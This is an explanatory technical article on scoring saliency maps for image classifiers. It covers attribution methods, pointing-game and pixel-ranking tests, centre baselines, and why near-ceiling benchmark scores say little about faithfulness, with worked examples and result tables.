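# Saturated benchmarks for saliency maps: what near-ceiling scores can and cannot show

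## What is a saliency map, and why is it hard to score one?

A saliency map shows how much each pixel of an input image contributed to an image classifier's output for one class, with brighter areas marking higher scores. An attribution method is the procedure that computes these scores. Researchers have proposed dozens of them over the last decade or so, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

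Researchers choose between methods by scoring their maps on tests. On some tests, several methods now score so close to the maximum that the scores no longer distinguish them. How much such a score shows depends on what a map is supposed to get right.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. Let f be the network's output for one class and x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the input, here the pixel values. An attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to f(x), relative to a baseline x′. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of any content, such as a black image, though several of the methods below don't use an explicit one. The saliency map is the attribution vector arranged in the shape of the image.

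Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* tests VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, on a picture of a dog guarding a book. The network's top class is "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. Two attribution methods, the gradient and SmoothGrad, highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. The Grad-CAM map looks wrong and may be, but the network may instead have picked up something near the book, in which case this map is the informative one. The chapter concludes "We just do not know" about a similar puzzle with a bowl of soup.

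### The attribution methods

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, often with the sign dropped. It measures how fast the output would change if pixel i changed a little, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. Input×gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. For a linear model, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the output.

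Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program takes 20 to 300 steps along the line. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times over, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

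aᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ ∂f(x + gₖ)/∂xᵢ, where each gₖ is Gaussian noise

Molnar's chapter gives the usual settings as 50 copies and a noise level of 10% to 20% of the pixel range. The same averaging works with other gradient methods. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, but the common variant that averages absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

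Guided backpropagation changes how the backward pass handles ReLUs, units found in many image networks that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The backward signal gets through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass and the returning signal is also positive, so evidence against the class drops out of the map. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents this rule alongside related ones.

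Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output f(x) and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer. At each neuron j it splits the relevance Rⱼ among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what they contributed, zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The pixel scores then sum to f(x), apart from what biases and stabilising constants absorb. One variant adds a small constant to the denominator, and another weights positive and negative contributions separately. On a ReLU network without bias terms, the variant with the small constant reduces to input×gradient, so a results table can list the same method twice under different names.

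Grad-CAM uses the output of the last convolutional layer, a stack of small grids called feature maps, Aₖ. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight wₖ, computes the sum Σₖ wₖAₖ, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The map is coarse because the grids are small. In *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026), the last convolutional layer of a brain-scan classifier has 8 × 8 cells for an image of 240 × 240 pixels, so each cell covers a square 30 pixels wide.

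Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers a patch of the image with a neutral value, runs the network again, and records the drop in the output, f(x) − f(x with the patch covered).

### No answer key

A test has to compare the map with something, but nobody knows the true attribution for a real network. One reason is that "contribution" has no unique meaning. Wang and colleagues note that there are as many unknown scores as features and only one prediction to constrain them. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives 0 and 1, because only the second feature changes along the path. Both results are correct, because they compare the point with different baselines.

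The remaining difficulty comes from the network. Training rewards correct labels, so a network can learn to rely on background or texture that often appears with a label. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used LRP to compare a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that pools statistics of small image patches, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. The two classifiers scored fairly close on "boat", with an average precision of 77% for the deep network and 71% for the Fisher vector classifier, but the deep network's relevance fell mostly on the boats and the Fisher vector classifier's on the water below them. For "sheep", the Fisher vector classifier relied on the texture of the wool and partly on the grass, while the deep network relied on the animal's outline.

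Bach and colleagues checked the Fisher vector maps before relying on them. They scrambled image regions in the order of their LRP scores, and the class score fell more sharply than with a random order. This supports the maps in general but doesn't prove what they show about the water.

They also defined a measure of context use, the mean relevance outside the box divided by the mean relevance inside it. They interpret a high value as a sign that the classifier uses a lot of context, but someone comparing attribution methods could interpret the same value as a sign of a bad map. Deciding which interpretation is right requires independent knowledge of either the model or the map, and we usually have neither.

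An annotated box or mask (the set of pixels that a test counts as correct), then, is only a stand-in for what the model used. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly image in which the leaf also receives attribution, and the model may in fact have used the leaf. They found that every empirical test they could think of mixed up three sources of error: unnatural images created by altering the input, a faulty model, and a faulty attribution method. They therefore used axioms to choose a method.

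### Faithfulness and localisation

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model uses, whether or not a person would find it sensible. Localisation is how well a map falls on the object or region that an annotator marked. The two are easy to confuse because they mostly coincide when a model works as intended.

A saliency map can correctly show that a classifier relies on something other than the object it names. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes one such classifier. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but relied on cues unrelated to the sums.) The Fisher vector classifier did well on the "horse" class of PASCAL VOC 2007, but its LRP maps for certain images put most of the relevance in the lower left corner, on a source tag that appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures.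 Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the classifier's "horse" decision but hardly changed a deep network's decision on the same images. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

We therefore know, about as well as we can know such things, that the tag matters to this model, so a map with its maximum on the tag is correct. A test that checks whether the maximum lies in the horse's bounding box would count that map as a miss, and would count a map that highlighted the horse for no reason as a hit. Lapuschkin and colleagues also built SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which clusters the maps of a whole dataset, and used it to find four strategies for "horse" in this classifier. One used the horse and rider, two used the tag (in portrait and in landscape images), and the last used wooden hurdles and other surroundings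 of riding.

Most cases are less clear. In the brain scans used by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, glioma and meningioma tumours occupy similar shares of the image, 3.9% and 4.7% on average. Yet the maximum of their best map fell inside the tumour for 23.6% of gliomas and 75.1% of meningiomas. Gliomas infiltrate the tissue around them, and the classifier may use swelling and signal changes outside the tumour mask. If it does, a faithful map would lose points. The researchers offer this as an interpretation, and it is plausible, but the glioma maps could also be worse.

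Localisation can rise with no matching gain in faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-tumour classifier with and without an extra objective that rewards Grad-CAM maps for moving with the image when it is flipped or cropped. The map's maximum fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of cases with the objective and 27.2% without it. They also used three measures of faithfulness, all of which alter the image in the order of the map's scores and track the output. One improved from 0.73 to 0.78, one worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and one stayed at 0.57. Both shifts are smaller than the standard deviation across the five test folds (0.06 to 0.07), so there seems to be no clear change in faithfulness. The extra objective also changes the network, so the comparison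 is between two models under one attribution method. The dataset also has a known bias, since earlier work could predict the tumour type from cues outside the tumour, such as anatomy and the choice of slice.

A pointing test checks whether a map's maximum, or most of its mass, lies in a given region, such as the box around the horse. A pixel-ranking test uses only the order of the pixels. It either compares the top-ranked pixels with a known mask or removes pixels in that order and records how the model's output changes.

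### Two meanings of "saturation"

Gradient saturation is a property of the model in which the output has flattened, so the gradient is close to zero even though the feature contributed a lot to the output. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, with 0 as the baseline. The output has changed by 0.993, but the gradient is only 0.034, so gradient and input×gradient both make the feature look nearly irrelevant. Integrated gradients returns the full 0.993 because its path includes the steep early part of the curve.

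A benchmark is saturated when its best entries score near the highest attainable score, with no statistically clear difference between them. This has little to do with gradient saturation, which need not lower a method's score. For example, if the output flattens only in a final sigmoid at the end of the network, every pixel's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the order of the pixels and the position of the maximum don't change.

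Flattening is a problem when it affects some features more than others. Add a second feature to the example, f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − exp(−5x₁) + 0.1x₂, and take the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives 0.993 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. The gradient gives 0.034 and 0.1, so it ranks x₂ first even though x₂ contributes less to the output.

### Why the scores matter

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a shift from using attributions to inspect decisions to using them to improve and control models. A bad map used to mislead mainly the person looking at it, but the paper warns that the known flaws of saliency maps can now become flaws of the procedures that rely on them.

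Finding spurious behaviour is the older of these uses. After finding the horse tags, Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy to discover that their deep network recognised some aeroplanes by the artificial padding at the image borders. They had missed this when they inspected the maps of all 20 classes by hand. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses statistics instead of inspection. Its method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution and compares the rankings from different models with permutation tests.

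In *Learn to Rank* (2026), researchers added a small white circle to every "sunglasses" picture and retrained an image classifier for one pass through the data. Its accuracy on such pictures rose to 100%. Their explainer, a separate network that had learned to produce maps for the original classifier, at first highlighted generic features of the class. An annotator would probably have preferred that map, but it moved to the circle only over several refinement steps against the retrained classifier.

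Correction is the newer use, and the evidence for it is more mixed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways to stop image classifiers from relying on spurious cues when data are scarce. Methods that use explanations generally did better than methods that don't. But the most consistent of them, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses minimally altered images that flip the model's decision, so its success is little evidence about saliency maps. Delzer and Bender used saliency maps mainly through SpRAy, which they applied to sort training images into groups with and without the spurious cue. Most of the correction methods need these group labels. SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and very small groups, and a correction based on the wrong groups can train the model to ignore the wrong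 feature.

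## How does a pointing test score a saliency map?

The best-known pointing test is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* to compare how well methods pick out one kind of object in a crowded photograph.

### The rules of the pointing game

For a photograph that contains a sheep and a dog, the attribution method produces one map for each class. The classes come from the annotators' labels, so the test scores the sheep map even if the network failed to recognise the sheep. The method scores a hit if the highest-scoring pixel in a map lies on any annotated object of that map's class, and a miss otherwise.

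The accuracy for a class c is

Acc_c = hits_c / (hits_c + misses_c)

and the final score is the mean of these accuracies over all classes. Rare classes therefore count as much as common ones. A method that hits 90 of 100 people and 5 of 10 sheep scores 70%, although 86% of its maps were hits.

Zhang and colleagues also widened every annotated region by a margin of 15 pixels. Some of the maps they compared were only 7 pixels along the shorter side before enlargement, and the margin let these compete with finer maps. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) used the same margin. It matters most for small objects. It turns a 40 × 40 pixel box into a 70 × 70 one, roughly tripling its area, but enlarges a 200 × 200 box by only about a third.

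The game uses two collections of photographs. One is the test part of PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 4,952 images and a box around each object. The other is a set of 40,137 images that Zhang and colleagues took from the validation part of COCO, a larger collection with 80 object categories. COCO's annotators traced the outlines of the objects, and many of its images contain several categories. A box is easier to hit than an outline because it usually includes some background, so a map that peaks on the grass between a sheep's legs scores a hit on VOC.

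The score depends only on the map's highest point. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that uses more of the map. They thresholded each map, drew the tightest box around what remained, and counted an error if the box overlapped too little with the annotated one. The contrastive version of their method did better at pointing than the plain version, but its error on the box test was 57.0%, against 38.7% for the plain version, because it tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, likewise found that different settings of their method were best for pointing and for drawing boxes. They suggest this may be because pointing requires only a single point on the object.

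Zhang and colleagues show two typical failures: a map peaks on the tap instead of the sink, or on the ski poles instead of the skis. They attribute both failures to the fact that these objects often appear together, so the maps may still be faithful, like those that marked the source tag on the horse pictures.

### What a large, central object is worth

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the frame, so pointing at the centre of an image often hits the object, especially if it is large. Zhang and colleagues tested a baseline that ignores the model and always points there. It scored 69.5% on VOC and 27.7% on COCO. One saliency method, LRP on a small convolutional network, scored lower on VOC, at 68.1%.

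Because the game is trivial for images with one dominant object, they also reported results on a "difficult" subset. An image belongs to this subset for a given class if it meets two conditions:

- The boxes (or outlines, on COCO) of that class together cover less than a quarter of the image.
- At least one other annotated class is present.

The centre baseline falls to 42.6% on the difficult part of VOC and 19.4% on the difficult part of COCO. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, rewrote the test in newer software and got almost the same baselines: 69.6% on all of VOC and 42.4% on its difficult part, and 27.8% on all of COCO and 19.5% on its difficult part. Later papers mostly build on this version, so the calculations below use its numbers.

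Suppose a new method raises the score on VOC from 88% to 90%. The centre baseline scores 69.6%, which is 30.4 points short of a perfect score. The two-point rise covers 6.6% of that distance, bringing the total covered from 61% to 67%. The new method also removes a sixth of the misses (10 per hundred instead of 12), which is equally true but sounds more impressive. Both calculations assume that 100% is attainable. If some annotations are wrong, or the network uses the surroundings of some objects, the highest attainable score is below 100% and the two points are a larger share of the gain that was still possible.

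The rescaling changes how the difficult subset compares with the full test set. In Fong and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, Grad-CAM scored 90.4% on all VOC images and 82.3% on the difficult ones. It covered 68% of the distance from the centre baseline to 100% on all images and 69% on the difficult ones, so it did about equally well relative to the baseline. The plain gradient scored 72.3% on all images and 56.8% on the difficult ones, which is 9% and 25% of that distance. The full test set therefore hides most of the gradient's advantage over the baseline.

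### Results from 2016 to 2020

The following table gives percent pointing accuracy on VOC 2007, first for all images and then for the difficult subset. GoogLeNet is an older convolutional network than ResNet-50.

| Method | Zhang and colleagues, GoogLeNet | Fong and colleagues, VGG-16 | Fong and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Rebuffi and colleagues, ResNet-50, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 / 42.6 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 69.6 / 42.4 |
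| Gradient | 79.3 / 61.4 | 76.3 / 56.9 | 72.3 / 56.8 | 83.9 / 70.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | – | 75.9 / 53.0 | 77.2 / 59.4 | 82.3 / 67.9 |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3 / 60.4 | 77.1 / 56.6 | 84.4 / 70.8 | 84.5 / 71.5 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 / 72.3 | 79.9 / 66.5 | 90.7 / 82.1 | 90.7 / 82.2 |
| Grad-CAM | – | 86.6 / 74.0 | 90.4 / 82.3 | 90.3 / 82.3 |
| Gradient × activation | – | – | – | 90.2 / 81.9 |
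| RISE | – | 86.9 / 75.1 | 86.4 / 78.8 | – |
| Extremal perturbations | – | 88.0 / 76.1 | 88.9 / 78.7 | – |

Excitation backprop, Zhang and colleagues' own method, sends a signal down from the class output. At every neuron, it splits the signal among the inputs with positive weights, in proportion to what they contributed. This is the same as the LRP rule that counts only positive contributions. The contrastive version subtracts a second map for "anything but this class", which it computes by flipping the signs of the class's output weights. Gradient × activation applies input×gradient to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score for the partly covered image.

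In 2016, the contrastive version led the next best method by about 10 points on the difficult images. By 2020, three methods scored within half a point of each other on ResNet-50, at 90.2%, 90.3% and 90.7%. Rebuffi and colleagues then combined maps from several layers, and their best weighting scheme brought gradient × activation to 91.2% on all images and 83.8% on the difficult ones.

The network and the layer affect the score much more than the method does. Contrastive excitation backprop scored 79.9% on VGG-16 and 90.7% on ResNet-50. The gradient rose from 72.3% to 83.9% on ResNet-50 when Rebuffi and colleagues computed it at its best layer instead of at the pixels. Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, but it scored below the centre baseline at most other layers. Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by its averaging step, which gives every position in the image the same weights.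 Earlier layers respond to features that many classes share, so with uniform weights nothing in the map is specific to the class. Comparing scores from two papers therefore means little unless both used the same network and layer.

Post-processing also affects the score. Zhang and colleagues slightly blurred the maps of the gradient, LRP and a third method because this raised their scores a little. Fong and colleagues had to do more for extremal perturbations, a method that looks for the region of a given size that best preserves the class score when everything else is blurred. Its output is a region with no highest point, so they computed regions of four sizes, added them up and blurred the sum with a Gaussian whose standard deviation was 9% of the image's shorter side. For COCO they chose smaller regions because the objects there are smaller. These choices are sensible, but they mean that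 the test scores the whole procedure, including steps that exist only because of the test.

No method came near the ceiling on COCO. The best method on ResNet-50, contrastive excitation backprop, scored 58.5%, which is 43% of the way from the centre baseline to 100%.

### Scoring all of the map

The energy-based pointing game replaces the highest point with a share. It adds up the scores inside the mask M and divides by the sum over the whole image:

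E = Σ_{i in M} aᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

Negative scores would make this ratio meaningless, so an evaluator first sets them to zero or takes absolute values. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues credit the measure to the 2020 paper that introduced Score-CAM, a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM. A map with all its mass on the object scores 1. A uniform map scores the fraction of the image that the mask covers, so the chance level varies by image and is high for large objects.

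Central objects raise scores here too. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) includes a control map that ignores the model and is just a smooth blob in the middle of the image. On the task of finding tumours in crops from microscope slides of lymph nodes, the blob scored 0.083 on the energy-based version of the test, compared with 0.049 for RISE, which uses the model, and 0.047 for a random map.

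The energy-based score has a weakness that the original game lacks. Adding the same constant to every pixel leaves the highest point where it was, but it changes the share. If the map's mean is m, the mask covers a fraction s of the image and the constant is c, the new score is

E′ = (E·m + s·c) / (m + c)

For a small object with s = 0.02 and a map with E = 0.5, adding a constant c equal to the map's mean cuts the score to 0.26. As c grows, the score approaches s, the chance level.

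This seems to happen in practice. Danese and colleagues tested RISE on VisA, a set of industrial photographs with small defects. Its maps were excellent by one measure, ranking a pixel on the defect above a pixel elsewhere 92% of the time. But its energy-based score was 0.021, hardly above the 0.019 of a random map, probably because RISE gives every pixel a positive score. The background has about fifty times the defect's area, so it holds almost all of the mass. The energy-based version suits maps with a meaningful zero, but it can badly underrate a method that only orders the pixels well.

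### The grid pointing game

Another variant changes the images. The grid pointing game joins pictures of different classes into an n × n grid, and asks for the map of each class in turn. Danese and colleagues used 500 grids per network, each with four pictures from ImageNet, the collection on which most of these classifiers learned their 1,000 classes. In spite of its name, the test usually scores mass and not a single point. If A⁺(p) is the positive part of the map at pixel p, the localisation score for the class in cell i is

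Lᵢ = Σ_{p in cell i} A⁺(p) / Σ_p A⁺(p)

where the lower sum runs over the whole grid. A uniform map scores 1/n², which is 0.25 on a 2 × 2 grid and 0.11 on a 3 × 3 grid.

The chance level is the same for uniform maps and for any method that returns the same map whatever the class, such as an edge filter or a blob in the centre. The map's shares in the n² cells add up to 1, so their mean is exactly 1/n², and a preference for the centre cannot raise it. This design avoids the problem of the 69.6% baseline and makes scores on different images comparable.

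The test is also more tolerant of context. A map that highlights the source tag in a horse picture gets full credit, since the tag lies in the right cell. The test therefore cannot distinguish maps that mark the horse from maps that mark the tag or an empty patch of sky above them. It also relies on the assumption that the evidence for a class lies only in its own cell. But an ordinary network processes the whole grid at once, so its score for one class may depend partly on the neighbouring pictures unless the tester disconnects the cells inside the network.

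Researchers can get around this problem by placing the evidence in the image themselves. Danese and colleagues trained small networks to detect a checkerboard square among other patterns, so they knew exactly which pixels were relevant. Their own method, which searches the image in smaller and smaller squares, scored at least 0.995 on the pointing test for images up to 8,192 pixels per side. That is at most one miss in 200, so a better method could score barely any higher.

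### Ties and coarse maps

Many maps have large flat areas, but the original rule is written for a single "maximum point". KernelSHAP and LIME, for example, divide the image into patches of similar pixels, hide random combinations of these patches and fit a simple model that gives each patch one score. Every pixel in the top patch then shares the maximum. Quantus, a software library for evaluating attribution methods, counts a hit if any of these pixels lies in the mask.

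*Playing the Network Backward* tests how much this rule matters on 565 ImageNet pictures with pixel-accurate masks. For KernelSHAP and LIME, the maximum typically covered more than 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in an image. The researchers rescored the maps in two ways. First, they drew one pixel at random from those that shared the maximum. Then they averaged every map over cells of 16 × 16 pixels, so that all methods had the same resolution. The results on ResNet-50 were as follows.

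| Method | Any maximal pixel | One random maximal pixel | After pooling to 16 × 16 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.965 | 0.825 | 0.912 |
| LIME | 0.926 | 0.729 | 0.844 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.959 |
| LRP (variant that boosts positive weights) | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.958 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.919 |
| Gradient | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.630 |

KernelSHAP leads by almost 4 points under the library's rule but falls behind Grad-CAM, LRP and SmoothGrad after pooling. Much of its lead came from the size of its patches. The same maps do poorly when scored by how much of their mass lies inside the mask. On ViT-B/16, a transformer that reads the image as patches of 16 × 16 pixels, KernelSHAP had the best pointing score, 0.961, but only 56.5% of its mass lay inside the mask, compared with 71.1% for the best method on that measure.

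Pooling also brings the top scores closer together. On VGG-16, the five best scores span 0.149 before pooling and 0.016 after it. The span shrinks from 0.123 to 0.040 on ResNet-50, and from 0.106 to 0.064 on ViT-B/16. Part of the apparent difference between methods therefore came from how grainy their maps were. The LRP variant in the table shows this most clearly on VGG-16, where its score rises from 0.692 to 0.908 because its brightest pixel often missed the object but its brightest neighbourhood usually hit it.

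The pooled scores are still generous, because a cell seems to count as a hit if any one of its 256 pixels touches the mask. An attention-based method for transformers, whose maps already consist of such cells, scores 0.878 both before and after pooling, but 0.784 with a randomly drawn pixel. Pooling therefore treats the methods more equally, but it also raises the scores of fine-grained maps towards the top of the scale, which may partly explain why the scores are now closer together.

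Resolution matters more for small objects than for large ones. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that a map cannot locate anything more precisely than one cell of the layer it comes from, so adding finer layers should help mainly with small targets. In their experiments on brain scans and VOC photographs, combining layers added 21 points to the pointing score for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest. On a test set full of large objects, the score would hardly have improved.

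None of these adjustments brings every method near the ceiling. The gradient's pointing scores in *Playing the Network Backward*, before and after pooling, were:

| Network | Before pooling | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.738 | 0.812 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.556 | 0.630 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.361 | 0.382 |

Using coarse cells raises the gradient's score by 7 points on each of the convolutional networks but only 2 on the transformer, so stray pixels do not explain most of the gradient's low scores. The best methods do not score near 1 on all data either. On photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 with pixel masks, the highest pointing score for the same transformer was 0.793, again from KernelSHAP under the rule that favours it, and the gradient scored 0.360. The transformer had been trained on ImageNet's classes, so the researchers had to match each VOC class to the closest ImageNet class, which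 may have reduced the number of hits for every method.

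## How does a pixel-ranking test score a saliency map?

Both kinds of pixel-ranking test first sort an image's pixels by their scores. One kind then compares the top pixels with a mask, which requires knowing the right pixels in advance. The other removes pixels in ranked order, which requires only the model.

### Comparing the top pixels with a mask

Let T be the set of the k highest-scoring pixels and M the mask. Precision at k is the share of T that lies in the mask:

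P@k = |T ∩ M| / k

With k = 1, precision at k is the pointing game without its margin. A random order scores |M|/n on average, where n is the number of pixels in the image. If k is larger than the number of pixels in the mask, even a perfect map scores below 1. With a mask of 50 pixels, for example, precision at 100 cannot exceed 0.5.

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) avoided this problem by setting k to the size of the mask, which makes the maximum score 1 on every image. They call this score relevance rank accuracy.

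Arras and colleagues use computer-generated test images of 3 to 10 geometric objects on a plain grey surface. The network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the mask covers that sphere. The background holds no information about the answer, so it cannot contain a clue like the source tag on the horse pictures. The right mask is less obvious for harder questions, so they made several for each, based on different assumptions about which objects matter. If the question is how many objects lie to the left of a grey cube, the narrowest mask covers only the cube and leaves out the objects the network has to count.

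The measure was meant to require only that most of the top pixels fall on the object, but a map scores 1 only if its top pixels fill the mask exactly. Suppose the network recognises metal by a bright reflection on the sphere. A faithful map would rank the reflection first and might order the other pixels more or less arbitrarily, so it would score well below 1.

The benchmark scores also depend on how the tester combines attribution scores before ranking the pixels. A colour image has three values per pixel, and many attribution methods score each value separately, so each pixel has three scores to combine into one. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of doing this and reported the best one for each method. They also chose each method's settings on the benchmark itself. Their results therefore show how well a method can score with good tuning, which may be better than a user would get.

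### Removing pixels in ranked order

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned the removal of pixels into a general test. A map gives an order of locations r₁, r₂, …, r_L, from the most to the least relevant. Starting from the original image x⁽⁰⁾ = x, the tester alters one location at a time:

x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, r_k)

Here g overwrites the location r_k with something uninformative. If the map is good, the class score f should fall quickly. Samek and colleagues measured this with the area over the perturbation curve, averaged over all images:

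AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0, …, L

In their experiments, each location was a 9 × 9 pixel block, which g filled with random values. They removed 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated this ten times to even out the randomness. On 5,040 images from each of three collections, LRP had a larger area than the gradient and deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation.

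Later versions of the test mostly differ in three choices:

- **What to remove.** Pixel flipping removes single pixels or small groups of them, and other versions remove patches.
- **In which order.** The tester can start with the most relevant pixels, in which case a fast drop is good, or with the least relevant ones, in which case a slow drop is good.
- **In which direction.** Deletion starts with the full image and removes the top pixels first. Insertion starts with an image that consists only of the fill value and puts the top pixels back first.

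Deletion and insertion are usually scored by the area under the curve. Dividing by the original output and the number of steps puts the deletion area on a common scale:

D = 1/n · Σₖ [f(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) + f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] / (2f(x)), for k = 1, …, n

A saliency map scores well if the area under the curve is low for deletion and high for insertion. Insertion is the same as removing the least relevant pixels first, but in reverse, because an image with its top k of n pixels restored is an image missing its n − k lowest-ranked pixels. With a fixed fill value, insertion and least-relevant-first removal therefore produce the same images and the same area under the curve.

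### A four-pixel example

This example uses a linear model with four input pixels, f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄, where every input starts at 1 and is replaced with 0 when removed. The original output is 10, and removing a pixel lowers it by that pixel's weight. The table gives the results for five removal orders. For precision at 2, the mask contains the two pixels with the largest weights.

| Weights in order of removal | Model output | Deletion area | Precision at 2 |
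|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 1, 2 | 10, 6, 3, 2, 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | 10, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 3, 4, 2, 1 | 10, 7, 3, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 9, 7, 4, 0 | 0.625 | 0 |

For the first row, the formula gives (8 + 4.5 + 2 + 0.5) / 40 = 0.375. No order gives a better deletion area. The best area is above zero because the evidence is spread over four pixels, and removing the most important one still leaves an output of 6.

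In this model, a random order scores 0.5 on average, because the areas of any order and its reverse add up to 1. An area of 0.40 is 80% of the way from random to the best possible order, but it would be only 20% of the way if the best possible score were zero. If all four pixels had the same weight, every order would score exactly 0.5 and the test could not distinguish a good map from a bad one.

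Swapping two neighbouring pixels in the ranking changes only one point on the curve. In a linear model, the swap changes the area by the difference between their contributions, divided by n · f(x). All three swaps in the table raise the area by 0.025 because the weights are evenly spaced. Contributions in real images are probably much less even. With contributions of 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the best area is 0.26. Swapping the first two pixels raises it to 0.335, but swapping the last two raises it only to 0.265. Mistakes late in the ranking therefore have little effect on the area when the low-ranked pixels all contribute close to nothing. Samek and colleagues' version does not measure these mistakes at all, since it stops after 15.7% of the image.

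Nobody knows the best attainable area for a real network. Four pixels have only 24 possible orders, but an image of 224 × 224 pixels has far too many to try. Arras and colleagues point out that a complete evaluation would include both a random order and the best order from an exhaustive search, but testers usually include only the random one.

Papers also differ in how they calculate deletion scores, so two scores are comparable only if they were calculated the same way. In the example, the correct order scores 0.375 with the formula above, 0.40 if the tester averages all five outputs, and 0.25 if the average leaves out the untouched image.

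### Why rescaling a map changes nothing

Applying a strictly increasing function φ to all the pixel scores in a map, for example by adding a constant or cubing them, does not change the map's score on any pixel-ranking test. Because φ(aᵢ) > φ(aⱼ) exactly when aᵢ > aⱼ, the pixels keep the same order. The top k pixels are therefore the same, and so are all the altered images and the model's outputs for them.

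*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) derives what several attribution methods return for a linear model. Input×gradient returns each pixel's contribution, which is 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the example. RISE returns half of each contribution plus a constant that is the same for all pixels, here giving 7, 6.5, 6 and 5.5. Both maps rank the pixels in the same order, so both have the ideal deletion area of 0.375. But the first map gives the top pixel 40% of the total, while the second gives it 28%, barely more than an equal share of 25%. This is how RISE could rank the pixels on small industrial defects so well in Danese and colleagues' tests and still do no better than chance on the share of mass inside the mask.

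A perfect ranking score thus does not measure how much more one pixel matters than another, although the brightness of a saliency map suggests such differences. Other common processing steps, such as blurring or taking absolute values of a map with negative scores, do change the order.

### Images unlike the training data

A photograph with a thousand scattered pixels blacked out is unlike the images the network was trained on. If the class score falls, the missing pixels may have been important evidence, or the score may have fallen just because the image is unusual.

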